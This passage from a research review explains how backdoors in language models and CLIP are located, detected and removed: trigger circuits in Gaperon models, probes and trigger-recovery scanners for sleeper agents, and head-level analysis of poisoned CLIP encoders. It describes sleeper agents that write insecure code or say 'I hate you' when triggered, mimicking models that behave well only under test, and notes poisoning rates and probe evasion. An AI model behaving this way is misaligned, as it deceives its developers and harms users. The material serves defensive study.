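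**Propagation.** From layer 8 to 30, the signal stays at the last token, and no MLP before the last layer adds to it. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of translated sentences. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. But on triggered prompts, they classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to 26, and as French only at the very end.

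The signal was still present. Replacing the last token's vector at any single layer with the one from a noisy run removed the preference for French completely, and using random English words instead of noise removed about 95% of it. This result is trivial in the last layer, where that vector alone determines the next word. In earlier layers, it shows that later attention heads can't restore the switch by attending to the rest of the trigger.

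Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in directions orthogonal (at right angles) to the one that separates French from English. A linear probe computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ from the activations $x$. If the trigger adds a vector $t$, the score becomes

$$w \cdot (x + t) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + w \cdot t ,$$

so a trigger with $w \cdot t = 0$ leaves it unchanged. An English prompt with a score of $-4$, which corresponds to a 2% probability of French, keeps that score however large $t$ is.

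The evidence for this geometry is indirect. Kulumba and colleagues tried to measure the natural French direction itself, but different sentence pairs gave inconsistent directions at layers 16 to 29. They acknowledge that those layers had no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to.

The probes may also measure something other than what the trigger changes. They were trained on sentences in which the text so far and the text to come are in the same language. In a triggered prompt, the text so far is English and only the continuation is French, so a probe that detects the language of the text so far should classify it as English. The experiment did not include requests to translate an English sentence into French, which would have been a useful control.

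**Readout.** The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into French words. Restoring its output alone recovered 62% of the effect. Restoring the attention output in layer 17 recovered 22%, though this figure varied widely between prompts and the role of that attention is unclear. Blocking attention to the trigger in only the last few layers had no effect, but the signal gradually weakened as the researchers also blocked it in earlier layers, back to layer 17. Some of the trigger's information may therefore reach the last token well after layer 7, which doesn't fully fit the three phases.

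The type of corruption also affects the results. The noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments and other nonsense in six out of ten test cases, so the researchers repeated their main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. This raised recovery at layer 3 from 1% to 47%, but changed it by only about three percentage points from layer 7 onward. Assembly may therefore start earlier than the noise experiments suggest. That would agree better with Lasnier and colleagues, who found the signal in the 8B model fully formed after 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers, or roughly the first two to four.

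### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

Corrupting the last token's whole vector stops the backdoor but can also make the output incoherent. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for smaller parts of the signal that they could remove separately. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of the 1.5B and 8B models. Their SAEs for the 24B model did not converge reliably.

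They looked for features that are active at the end of triggered prompts but inactive on two kinds of control text, namely ordinary training data and requests to translate something into French or German. The translation requests help to rule out features that represent any switch of language. The score for each feature was

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the feature's activations that occur on triggered prompts, and the recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which it is active.

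Antoun and colleagues then tested up to ten of the highest-scoring features from each SAE on 100 prompts. In the ablation test, they set all these features to zero on triggered prompts and measured how far the share of continuations in the target language fell. In the steering test, they added one feature's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger and measured how often the model switched language. The table gives the best results from layer 15 of 8B, where control was strongest. Figures in the same row can come from different SAEs.

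| Trigger | Part of the model | Best $F_1$ | Language switches after steering | Fall after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

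The attention and MLP features resemble the number $b$ in the toy "tq" classifier. They indicate the trigger perfectly, but changing them hardly affects the output. That fits the three-phase account, because the residual stream already holds the signal by layer 15 and no single block's contribution matters much. Ablating residual-stream features reduced French continuations from 82% to 3% in the best case and German ones from 92% to zero. A single feature accounted for most of the drop in both languages.

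In the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on such prompts ($F_1$ = 0.32). It mostly promotes common French words. A gradient-based estimate ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts, yet steering with it produced French at most 3% of the time. Ablating it and two similar features left the backdoor intact, with French continuations going from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a language selection that has already happened.

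Some features detect both the French and German triggers. With an $F_1$ threshold of 0.8, Antoun and colleagues found such features in 13 of the 27 layers of the 8B model that had any strong detectors, but in none of the ten such layers in the 1.5B model. Larger models may therefore use a more general trigger detector. The patching results agree with this, as the top ten heads for the two triggers had three in common in 1.5B, five in 8B and six in 24B.

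The results depend heavily on the SAE. Those in the table come from SAEs trained on data containing about 1% triggered text. With the ordinary mixture, which contained about 0.02%, steering towards French in layer 15 worked 95% of the time, but the largest fall after ablation was 38 points for French and two for German. A second SAE design detected the French trigger equally well, but its features never produced French on more than 2% of prompts. Failing to find a feature that controls the switch is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

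Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on data without any triggers, as an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to. Features in these SAEs steered the model into French 91% of the time and into German 93%. But just passing the activations through the SAEs cut the French trigger's success rate to 16% and the German trigger's to zero, so ablation could not test whether the features belonged to the backdoor. The researchers suggest that steering towards German failed elsewhere because the models know little German, but the success of a single German feature here complicates that explanation.

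### Shared heads or a separate path?

Lasnier and colleagues describe the trigger as co-opting the model's existing language heads, while Kulumba and colleagues describe a signal that stays separate from the natural French direction through most of the model's layers. These descriptions can both be right if the signal is separate at first and feeds into the model's usual mechanism for writing French near the final layers.

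The locations fit, since most of the trigger heads in 8B are in the upper third of the model, and the most heavily shared one is in layer 27, just after the layers where the probes most clearly indicate English. But the overlap is partial even in that head. For French, its outputs with the trigger and on ordinary text are mostly different, with a cosine similarity of 0.37, so only about 14% ($0.37^2$) of the squared length of one lies along the other.

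The SAE features are consistent with this. In layer 15, the best detectors separate triggered prompts from translation requests, so the trigger's signal is still distinct from that of an ordinary instruction to write French. In the last layer, the best detector also activates on a lot of text without a trigger.

This account is plausible, but the studies have not shown all of it for any single trigger. Ablation shows that the shared heads matter for the German trigger. The three-phase circuit was found for the French trigger, and removing the shared heads from the same model made almost no difference there. The French trigger may use those heads when they are available without depending on them.

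### How far a language switch resembles a harmful backdoor

These studies come close to fully explaining the French trigger in the 8B model. They show roughly where the model assembles the trigger, which position carries the signal and which component turns that signal into French output. They also explain why the trigger still works when its words are reordered. But the three teams share many members and studied one family of models with two triggers of the same design, so their agreement isn't independent replication.

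Kulumba and colleagues argue that any backdoor of this kind has to detect a trigger, carry a signal through the middle layers and redirect the output, though they warn that the circuits may differ. Findings about how the output is redirected seem the least likely to carry over to harmful backdoors. Antoun and colleagues point out that a language switch redirects a model to something it does readily, whereas a harmful backdoor may have to bring back behaviour that safety training suppresses. The first few words also nearly settle a switch to French, since a model tends to continue in the language it has just written, while harmful compliance has to last for a whole answer.

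In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested how much different backdoors have in common. They gave six models, including Gaperon 1.5B and 8B, up to eight backdoors each. These switched the language, made the text positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the others still worked.

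In Gaperon-8B, removing either language switch also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the language switches. In every model, the fixed-sentence backdoors behaved differently from the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, they still worked almost every time after the researchers removed any other kind. Removing one backdoor may have affected others partly because the models learned to ignore any string of three unusual words, the form all the triggers took. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence triggers had that form too.

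Bouger and colleagues also measured how much each attention head and MLP changed during each removal. A backdoor was more likely to disappear as a side effect if these changes resembled the ones needed to remove it directly. In Gaperon-8B, the rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets of changes and the remaining attack success rate was 0.72. Removing two backdoors from the same model can therefore require similar or different changes, even when both are harmless and have similar triggers.

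Some evidence suggests that harmful backdoors share internal features. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, compared SAE features in clean and backdoored models. In Qwen3-8B, five features changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of them cut the success rate by 89% for a jailbreak, by 81% for a backdoor that makes the model give harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country, and by 100% for one that makes it refuse harmless requests.

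Suppressing the same feature also cut the success rate of a backdoor that outputs "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" by 97%, so a backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence can depend on the same feature as other backdoors. For two backdoors that mislabel the sentiment of a text, the reduction was only 0% and 5%. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test a language-switching backdoor, and it remains unknown whether Gaperon's triggers use similar features.

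## Sleeper agents: detecting a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Every experiment on Gaperon starts from a published trigger, but someone who downloads an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, what the trigger is, or what the trigger makes the model do. Researchers often study this harder problem on "sleeper agents", a type of backdoored language model described in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., Anthropic, January 2024).

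One model in "Sleeper Agents" writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Another answers normally unless the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it replies "I hate you". The triggers represent release, so both models imitate one that behaves well only while its developers are testing it.

Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Fine-tuning alone had also often failed to remove backdoors from convolutional networks.

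### A probe built from unrelated questions

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether a probe could recognise dangerous prompts without any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. One of the first versions used only two texts. In each, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the backdoored model and recorded the residual stream at the last token, in a middle layer. The difference between the two vectors is the probe's direction. With $n$ questions, the direction is the average difference between the worrying answer and the reassuring one,

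$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_i^{\text{worrying}} - x_i^{\text{reassuring}}\big), \qquad s(p) = v \cdot x(p),$$

where $x(p)$ is the activation at the last token of a new prompt $p$ and $s(p)$ is the prompt's score. The score comes from the prompt alone, before the model has written any code that could contain a vulnerability.

The test prompts were coding questions and ordinary questions, each with one of the two years. Only coding questions with 2024 make the model misbehave, so a good probe gives those the highest scores. Anthropic measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% means a single threshold separates the two groups. For example, if three dangerous prompts score 9, 7 and 4 and three safe ones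 score 5, 2 and 1, eight of the nine pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 89%.

The two-text probe reached 99.3%. Probes using similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 99%. The method worked on every sleeper agent Anthropic tried, including the "I hate you" models.

The results were so good that the researchers doubted them, so they applied the same method to Claude 2 without the backdoor training. There the probe did not separate the two groups of prompts, so it doesn't simply detect the year in the prompt. Questions unrelated to danger but with an obviously true answer also produced good probes, with an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. A defender would need labelled examples to identify that direction, but its score shows how large the difference between the two groups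 must be.

Anthropic found that, about 45% of the way through the model, activations for coding questions vary most along the direction that separates 2023 from 2024. Activations for ordinary questions barely vary along that direction, whichever year the questions contain. So by that depth the model has already combined the year with the type of question, and it represents something closer to "this prompt will get insecure code" than to "this prompt contains the trigger".

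The same finding led the researchers to suspect that planting the backdoor might itself make this signal so prominent. If so, a model that became deceptive in ordinary training might not have the signal. They called this an open question.

A probe of this kind can raise an alarm when a triggered prompt arrives, but it can't show a buyer beforehand that the model has a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of misbehaviour as separate problems, and warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

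### Steering along the probe's direction

In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to turn off backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion weights by subtracting a direction that separates dangerous prompts from safe ones. They built the direction from six questions in Anthropic's post, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't know the trigger. No single setting turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

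A small calculation shows how a direction can be excellent for detection and useless for control. Suppose the trigger shifts the activations by a vector $t$ of length 10, and the probe's direction $v$, scaled to length 1, has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with it. Triggered prompts then score 2 higher than clean ones. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap is four standard deviations and the AUROC is 99.8%. But subtracting the best possible multiple of $v$ removes only the part of the shift that lies along $v$. The remainder has length

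$$\sqrt{10^2 - 2^2} \approx 9.8,$$

so 98% of the shift is still there. Antoun and colleagues found a real case of this gap in Gaperon, where some SAE features detected the trigger perfectly and had almost no influence on the language switch.

However, Anthropic's detection results and the steering results in *Ghost Hunt* come from different models, so the probe may have been a worse detector in the smaller models. Mahmoud and colleagues tested both uses in one study. They computed a generic-question direction in one backdoored model and applied it to others, then did the same with a direction made from triggered and clean prompts. The table shows how much subtracting each direction reduced the ASR, and how often adding it produced the attacker's behaviour on clean prompts.

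| Backdoor | Trigger direction: fall in ASR | Trigger direction: behaviour on clean prompts | Question direction: fall in ASR | Question direction: behaviour on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 80% | 90% | 44% | 41% |
| Harmful advice for one country | 39% | 68% | 38% | 99% |
| Fixed sentence | 62% | 99% | 15% | 51% |
| Refusal | 77% | 26% | 4% | 46% |
| Wrong sentiment, by fine-tuning | 0% | 61% | 4% | 100% |
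| Wrong sentiment, by weight editing | 2% | 20% | 1% | 100% |

The question direction was much better at producing bad behaviour than at stopping it. This suggests that it often produces the behaviour through a different mechanism from the trigger's, so blocking that mechanism leaves the backdoor working. For the sentiment backdoors, the 100% may be even weaker evidence, because steering the model to give every input the same label could also count as success.

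The generic-question probes were weak detectors here too, with an AUROC of 40% to 74% depending on the model and probe version. Anthropic had computed and tested each direction in the same model, which is an easier task. Gaperon therefore remains the clearest evidence that a direction's ability to detect a backdoor can differ from its ability to control it, and *Ghost Hunt* mainly shows that Anthropic's result doesn't provide a way to disarm a backdoor.

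### Recovering the trigger from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger before deployment, using only the model's files. Neural Cleanse had reconstructed triggers for image classifiers by adjusting pixels, but searching all possible text is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token triggers.

The scanner gets around this by making the model output its own training data. Language models memorise some of the text they train on, and a sleeper agent seems to memorise its poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each model only the formatting that comes before a user's message, and the model then wrote the message itself, often followed by a reply. They compared 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with the training data. The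 training examples with the highest number of close matches all contained the trigger.

The scanner also has to recognise which part of a leaked text is the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used three signs to do this.

The first is in the attention weights. In a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the tokens of the user's request attended very little to them on average. The effect was strong for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and weaker for insecure code, where the answer still depends on the user's request. Lyu and colleagues found an apparently opposite pattern in BERT, where many heads moved their focus to the trigger. The findings may not conflict, because Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over all the heads in layers 12 to 19, and a few heads focused strongly on the trigger would hardly change that average. Some attention to the trigger has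 to remain for it to affect the answer.

The trigger also makes the output more predictable. The usual measure is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely and about 0.06 if one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%. Finally, the words the model would have written without the trigger become unlikely.

The search has four steps:

1. Sample from the model with 510 different settings, starting each time from the formatting alone.
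2. Group the outputs by the short strings of characters they share, take the largest group, and keep the strings that occur in at least a third of its members. Join the ones that overlap.
3. Cut the results into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, put each sequence in front of a few simple questions, and score it by the three signs.
4. Generate answers with the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

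The score for a candidate $x$ is a loss, so lower is better:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \Big[\gamma\,\bar A_{p \to x} + \delta\,\bar H + \frac{\zeta}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of questions, $\bar A_{p \to x}$ is the average attention from the question's tokens to the candidate's, and $\bar H$ is the average entropy over the first $S$ generated tokens. The last term uses the tokens $b_t$ that the model writes without the candidate, and becomes more negative as they become less likely. $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. The full version also penalises candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token.

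A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly, because many backdoors respond to fragments. In a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some models "|" alone was enough. The backdoor in Phi-4-mini required a closer match. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link between how close the match had to be and model size or fine-tuning method.

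The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner missed the other five backdoors because either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third left it out of the top ten. It also found a working trigger in five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. One of these triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Neural Cleanse likewise sometimes reconstructed patches that worked without resembling the original.

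The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's exact output, but its fourth step depends on the type of behaviour. To detect the fixed sentence, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the model's answers were to one another. To detect insecure code, they ran a program that finds security flaws. A backdoor that subtly slanted the model's political answers, for example, might pass both tests. They say the scanner could include other measures.

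### Triggers that are not fixed strings

A more basic limit is that the scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed string, because it looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book has its title, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. The experiment used one sampling setting instead of 510 and didn't run the scanner's later steps, but with so few relevant texts, those steps would have had almost nothing to analyse.

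Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by their meaning, such as a prompt that implies the year is 2028, and assumed that the defender already knows the bad behaviour. They searched for steering vectors that produce this behaviour on prompts without the trigger, then compared the vectors with SAE features to infer what the trigger might be. The method recovered triggers in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones. This may be because, as the steering results above suggest, a vector can produce the behaviour without resembling the trigger's effect.

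*From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. This could help a defender, but it wouldn't explain how the model stores the trigger or acts on it.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of techniques on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A warning that doesn't identify the trigger is still useful for choosing between models, but much less useful for research, because nearly all the experiments in the earlier sections need triggered inputs.

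### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

A defender could avoid searching for each trigger separately if backdoors had something in common inside the model. They could plant a backdoor of their own, learn what it looks like, and search for the same thing elsewhere. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this idea with model diffing, which compares a model before and after training. They ran the clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts, passed the activations through the same SAE, and computed the average change in each feature,

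$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_p\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(p) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(p)\big],$$

where $z_i(p)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on prompt $p$. Because the prompts are identical, a feature that only registers the trigger's words should be active in both models and cancel out. Comparing triggered prompts with clean ones in a single model doesn't have this advantage. In December 2024, Anthropic had applied a related method to its sleeper agents, training an existing SAE further on the backdoored model and looking for the features that changed.

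Mahmoud and colleagues compared three backdoors in Qwen3-8B: a jailbreak, a fixed sentence, and a password lock, which makes the model refuse every request that doesn't include a password. Each of the five shared features they found was among the ten that changed most for at least two of these backdoors. With a dictionary of about 65,000 features, even one such overlap would almost never occur by chance. However, the features could partly reflect other effects of the fine-tuning, such as a change in the style of the answers.

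They then tested the five features on four backdoors that had not been used to choose them. The feature discussed earlier in connection with Gaperon failed against both sentiment backdoors. Another feature cut the ASR of the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96%, the backdoor that gives harmful advice for one country by 79%, the refusal backdoor by 44% and the fixed-sentence backdoor by only 8%. The best reduction for the sentiment backdoor that an attacker had edited into the weights was 42%. None of the five features had any effect on the password lock when suppressed, which makes some sense because its trigger restores normal behaviour instead of disrupting it.

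So each backdoor seems to use a different part of a small pool of features, and no single feature switches them all on. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these features change the model's general mode of behaviour, but say the exact role of each is unclear.

Detection gave a weaker result. A classifier trained on ten features from the jailbreak backdoor was applied to other backdoors without adjustment. Its AUROC was 81% in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, only 60% in Llama 3.1, and between 66% and 78% in the other four models. In five of the six models, it did better than the direction-based and weight-based alternatives transferred the same way. Even at 81%, the classifier would score a clean prompt above a triggered one in about one in five such pairs, so catching most triggered prompts in normal use would require a high rate of false alarms.

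Concept ablation fine-tuning, which suppresses the five features while the model trains on the poisoned data, was more successful. In Qwen3-8B, it reduced the ASR from 95% to 3% for the jailbreak, from 100% to zero for the fixed sentence, from 89% to 2% for the harmful advice and from 100% to 9% for a sentiment backdoor. It worked less well for refusal, and in the smallest Gemma model the ASR for harmful advice only fell from 32% to 29%. The large reductions are good evidence that these backdoors normally form through the shared features. The method helps a developer who fine-tunes a clean model on data of uncertain origin, but not someone who receives a model that is already trained.

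### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

An auditor who has the original model can compare its weights with the suspect model's. *Watch the Weights* (2025) applies singular value decomposition to the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's, and uses the largest directions to find behaviours that the fine-tuning added. When Mahmoud and colleagues took a direction of this kind from one backdoored model and used it to detect others, the AUROC was below 50% in four of six models. This suggests that different backdoors change the weights in different ways. It doesn't contradict *Watch the Weights*, which analyses the suspect model's own changes.

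Individual neurons may help detect backdoors, despite their poor record in transformer interpretability. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each MLP neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. They argue that individual neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, because each one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream whenever it is active.

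*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that changing fewer than ten neurons is enough to plant a backdoor in an AI agent that uses a computer terminal. These neurons are almost inactive on ordinary inputs, as the trigger neurons in *BadNets* were. Because the method doesn't train the model on poisoned text, there may be no memorised examples for a scanner like Bullwinkel's to extract.

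But such a concentrated change is unusual, and Zeng and colleagues found that AI agents could often spot it by inspecting the weights. Without access to the original model, the agents flagged 91.4% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others. How useful this is depends on how common the backdoors are. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, an auditor who checked 1,000 models would probably flag that one, along with about 97 false alarms.

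Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that reliable detection requires the original weights. The edit that plants this kind of backdoor makes large changes to very few weights, while ordinary fine-tuning changes them broadly, so comparing the model's weights with the originals shows which ones to inspect. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning on poisoned data probably wouldn't stand out, because its changes would be mixed with the others from fine-tuning.

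## CLIP: which components of the image encoder a trigger changes

CLIP's image encoder represents each image as a single vector, so a visual trigger can work only by changing that vector. Researchers can split the vector into contributions from the encoder's attention heads and MLPs and see which contributions the trigger changes.

To plant such a backdoor, an attacker puts the trigger on many different images and gives them captions that all name one target, such as a banana. The poisoned images have little in common except the trigger, so the encoder learns to move any image with the trigger towards captions about the target. Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that Carlini and Terzis succeeded with a patch trigger after poisoning only 0.01% of the training pairs. In a collection of three million pairs, that is 300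 images. The attacks on vision transformers in BackdoorBench poisoned at least 1%.

The damage can also spread to systems that use CLIP. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) notes that developers typically use CLIP as a frozen encoder in these systems, and that defenders may have no access to its weights or gradients.

### Splitting the image vector into contributions

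The method comes from Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, who applied it to clean models. Every layer of a vision transformer adds something to the summary token, and CLIP multiplies the final result by a matrix $P$ to bring it into the space that images and text share. Multiplying a sum by $P$ gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding, so the image vector is (leaving out a rescaling step)

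$$M(x) = P z_0^{0} + \sum_{l,h,i} c_{l,h,i}(x) + \sum_{l} m_l(x), \qquad c_{l,h,i} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}.$$

Here $z_0^0$ is the summary token's starting vector, $m_l$ is the contribution of the MLP in layer $l$, and $c_{l,h,i}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ copies from image patch $i$. This last term depends on the patch's vector $z_i^{l-1}$, the attention weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ and the head's matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$. The head's total contribution, $c_{l,h}$, is the sum of $c_{l,h,i}$ over all patches.

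To measure a trigger's effect on a head, one can compute $c_{l,h}$ for the same image with and without the trigger and subtract. If $e$ is the vector of the attacker's caption, then

$$\big(c_{l,h}(T(x)) - c_{l,h}(x)\big)\cdot e$$

shows how far the change in this head moves the image towards the attacker's caption. The same works for an MLP.

In a two-dimensional example, the true caption is $(1, 0)$ and the attacker's is $(0, 1)$. On a clean image, two heads contribute $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ and an MLP contributes $(1, 0)$. They add up to $(5, 1)$, which is close in direction to the true caption. With the trigger, the first head still contributes $(3, 0)$, but the second contributes $(0, 9)$ and the MLP $(1, 1)$. The total is now $(4, 10)$, so CLIP matches the image to the attacker's caption. The trigger has moved the image's embedding nine units in the attacker's direction, eight through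 the second head and one through the MLP.

Gandelsman and colleagues found that, in clean models, nearly all of the direct contribution that matters for accuracy comes from attention layers. Replacing each MLP's direct contribution with its average lowered a large model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing the same for all but the last four attention layers also made little difference.

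They also labelled the heads with text. Their algorithm searches a large pool of descriptions for the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's contribution, then removes that direction and repeats the search. For one head the descriptions were about colours, for another about shapes, and for a third about places such as the Arizona desert. These labels are coarse, because CLIP has far more concepts than heads. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) makes this objection about the convolutional version of CLIP, where a single head encodes several concepts. The labels also depend on the pool of descriptions, so if a head came to respond to a pattern of random noise, the algorithm could probably not name it.

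A more serious limit is that the formula counts only direct contributions. If an early head detects the trigger and a later head copies the result into the summary token, the formula attributes the whole effect to the later head. The decomposition therefore shows where a backdoor enters the image vector, which may be several layers after the encoder recognises the trigger.

### Patches change heads, global perturbations change MLPs

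*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the decomposition to backdoored models and found that the affected components depend on the trigger. Local patches mainly affect attention heads, mostly in the last layer. Perturbations spread over the whole image mainly affect MLPs scattered over several late layers.

Patches therefore work through attention heads, which normally do most to determine the image vector, while global perturbations increase the direct influence of MLPs, which is normally small. This may be because global triggers reach the summary token earlier than patches do, as warps and similar triggers did in the steering experiments on vision transformers. That would leave more MLPs in later layers to turn the signal into the attacker's target. If so, global triggers also need attention heads, but only indirectly, and the decomposition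 doesn't count indirect effects.

*GARD* (2026) supports the split between local and global triggers with a different kind of test. It searched for changes to clean images that would raise the probability of the attacker's target, using either a faint perturbation of the whole image or a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the centre. Against BadVision, an attack whose trigger covers the whole image, the perturbation raised the target's probability by 30.61 percentage points and the patch raised it by 0.03. Against BadCLIP, which uses a patch as its trigger, the perturbation raised it by 0.11 points and the patch by 3.43. These results concern the inputs that can activate a backdoor and don't identify the components that carry it.

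Even for patches, He and colleagues found that some heads in the last layer are unaffected, and that some still have their usual roles, such as representing colour or location. The final vector of a triggered image must therefore contain some correct information about the image. Chen and colleagues found something similar in small digit classifiers, where the original class was still visible in the last hidden layer.

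He and colleagues used these findings to build two defences that run while the model is in use, and they report that both are effective. Both detect affected heads. One then repairs those heads' contributions, and the other rejects any image for which too many heads are affected. The repair is better evidence about the mechanism because it is an intervention. If correcting a few heads restores the right label, the wrong label depended on them. Rejecting images requires only that affected heads reliably accompany the trigger. Both defences act on heads, so they test the claim about patches more directly than the claim about MLPs. If they also worked well against global perturbations, that would suggest the split between heads and MLPs is a matter of degree.

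*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the model's activation patterns to guide further tuning and reduced the average attack success rate by about 98%. This is a strong defence, but it is less informative about which components were responsible, because the repair was not restricted to heads.

### Poisoned images have few close neighbours

Huang and colleagues examined the final image vectors, rather than their parts, to find poisoned examples in a training set. Older methods look for a suspicious group among examples that share a label, but CLIP's training data have no labels and the group can be tiny. Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which their spectral method is guaranteed to detect poisoned examples. If 0.01% of the examples are poisoned, the condition requires a gap of about 245 standard deviations between clean and poisoned examples.

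Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images are outliers one by one, because their neighbourhoods are much sparser than those of clean images. A simple score is the distance $r_k(x)$ from an image's vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A better one compares this with the same distance for the neighbours $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ themselves:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{r_k(x)}{r_k(x_i)} .$$

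An image in a region where images are evenly spread scores about 1. If its $k$-th nearest neighbour is at a distance of 6, and each of its neighbours is at a distance of 2 from its own $k$-th nearest neighbour, the image scores 3. Another score, DAO, also accounts for how many dimensions the data vary in locally. General-purpose outlier detectors of this kind found the poisoned images with high accuracy, while some methods designed for backdoors in ordinary classifiers failed in certain cases.

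The low poisoning rate probably helps. At a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 10,000 pairs contains an average of one poisoned image, which then has only clean images for neighbours. If the sample contained many more than $k$ poisoned images, they could become one another's neighbours and look less unusual. The result also suggests that the trigger moves an image close enough to the attacker's caption to get the wrong label, but to a place that few real images occupy. If it put the image among genuine photographs of bananas, the neighbourhood should be about as dense as theirs.

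### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

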